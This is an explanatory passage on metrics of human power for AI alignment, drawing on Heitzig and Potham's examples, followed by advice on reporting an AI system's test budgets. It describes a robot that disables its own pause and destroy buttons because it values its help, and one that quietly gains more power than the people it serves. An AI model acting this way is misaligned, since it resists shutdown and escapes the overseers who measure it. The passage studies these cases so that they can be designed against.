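The exponent ζ is greater than 1 (Heitzig and Potham suggest 2), so a reliable choice between two outcomes scores higher than a choice between two coin tosses. Someone who can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power.

An optimal-policy measure would set every $V_h$ to the best probability that any policy could achieve, and this can hide a serious loss of control. Suppose a factory's owner can stop its machines by pressing a button, and may want them to run or to stop. The owner can be certain of getting either, which gives 1 bit of power. The control system then replaces the button with a lock whose code follows from a published calculation. The owner has time to check only 100 of the 1,000 candidate codes. Some policy still enters the right code, so the optimal-policy score is still 1 bit, but the owner would succeed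 in stopping the machines only 10% of the time. With ζ = 2, the owner's power is now $\log_2(1 + 0.1^2)$, or about 0.014 bits.

The two kinds of measure can also move in opposite directions. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot decides how many options, $k$, to offer a person, each of which leads to a different goal. The person picks the right option with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+k-1)$. The table shows the results for ζ = 2 and $e^\beta = 20$.

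| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Power with human limits (bits) | Power of an ideal chooser (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 19 | 0.53 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | −1.4 | 10.0 |

A robot that maximised the last column would keep adding options long after the person had lost track of them. If the measure included human limits, the robot would stop at 19. It would also have a reason to help people think, because a higher β raises their score.

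*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version of the metric from axioms and shows that it can make a robot ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, one confirmation reduces the chance that the robot carries out the wrong order to about 1.2%. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment doesn't account for mistakes.

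The evidence that an AI system could use such a metric is still slight. In all five training runs in a grid world, a robot trained to increase a simulated person's power learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way. Heitzig and Potham say that tests with real people in large environments are still "crucially needed".

Their metric depends on the model of human behaviour. If β is too high, the metric becomes an optimal-policy measure again, and the system will act as if people can cope with a thousand options. If β is too low, the system may withhold options that people could handle. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce convenient but inaccurate models. It would therefore be safer for someone other than the system to estimate people's limits by observing what they manage in practice.

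The metric also counts the system's own help as part of a person's power. In a model of a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, the robot usually enables only the pause button, because destroying the robot would end its help for good. If the robot estimates that its help is valuable enough, it may disable both buttons.

A rise in human power can also hide a larger rise in the system's power. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that opens boxes of switches, and people can read fewer than half of the labels. The robot hands over the switches whose labels people can read and keeps the rest, so people gain power with every box but the robot gains more. An overseer who measured only people's power would see steady improvement. Measuring both requires a measure that can represent the limits of people and of the robot, since an ideal chooser could use every switch whether or not its label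 was readable.

### Reporting an AI system's abilities

An AI system's test score depends on the budget used in the test as much as people's scores depend on human limits. Suppose a developer considers the robot safe to leave on the porch if its chance of opening the door is below 20%. The developer tests it with 100 checks and correctly reports a 10% chance. A customer then runs the same software with 500 checks, and the chance is 50%. The customer needed to know that the 10% figure was for 100 checks.

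A developer could report the optimal-policy ceiling without stating a budget, which is safe but often gives a figure too high to be useful. A curve of success against budget is more informative. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, extra tokens helped much more on some benchmarks than on others, so a customer can't predict from a single figure how much a larger budget would help.

In addition to the token budget, a tester should state the time limit, the memory, the number of attempts, any hints, and the program around the model that allocates these resources.

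Testers should choose the budget differently for people and for AI systems. A test of human power should give people only the time and help they will really have, because overrating what they can do hides a loss of control. If a test underrates an AI system, developers may miss a danger, so it should allow at least as much computation as anyone is likely to give the system, plus any it might acquire for itself. If the system's score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the developer should report that score as a lower bound.
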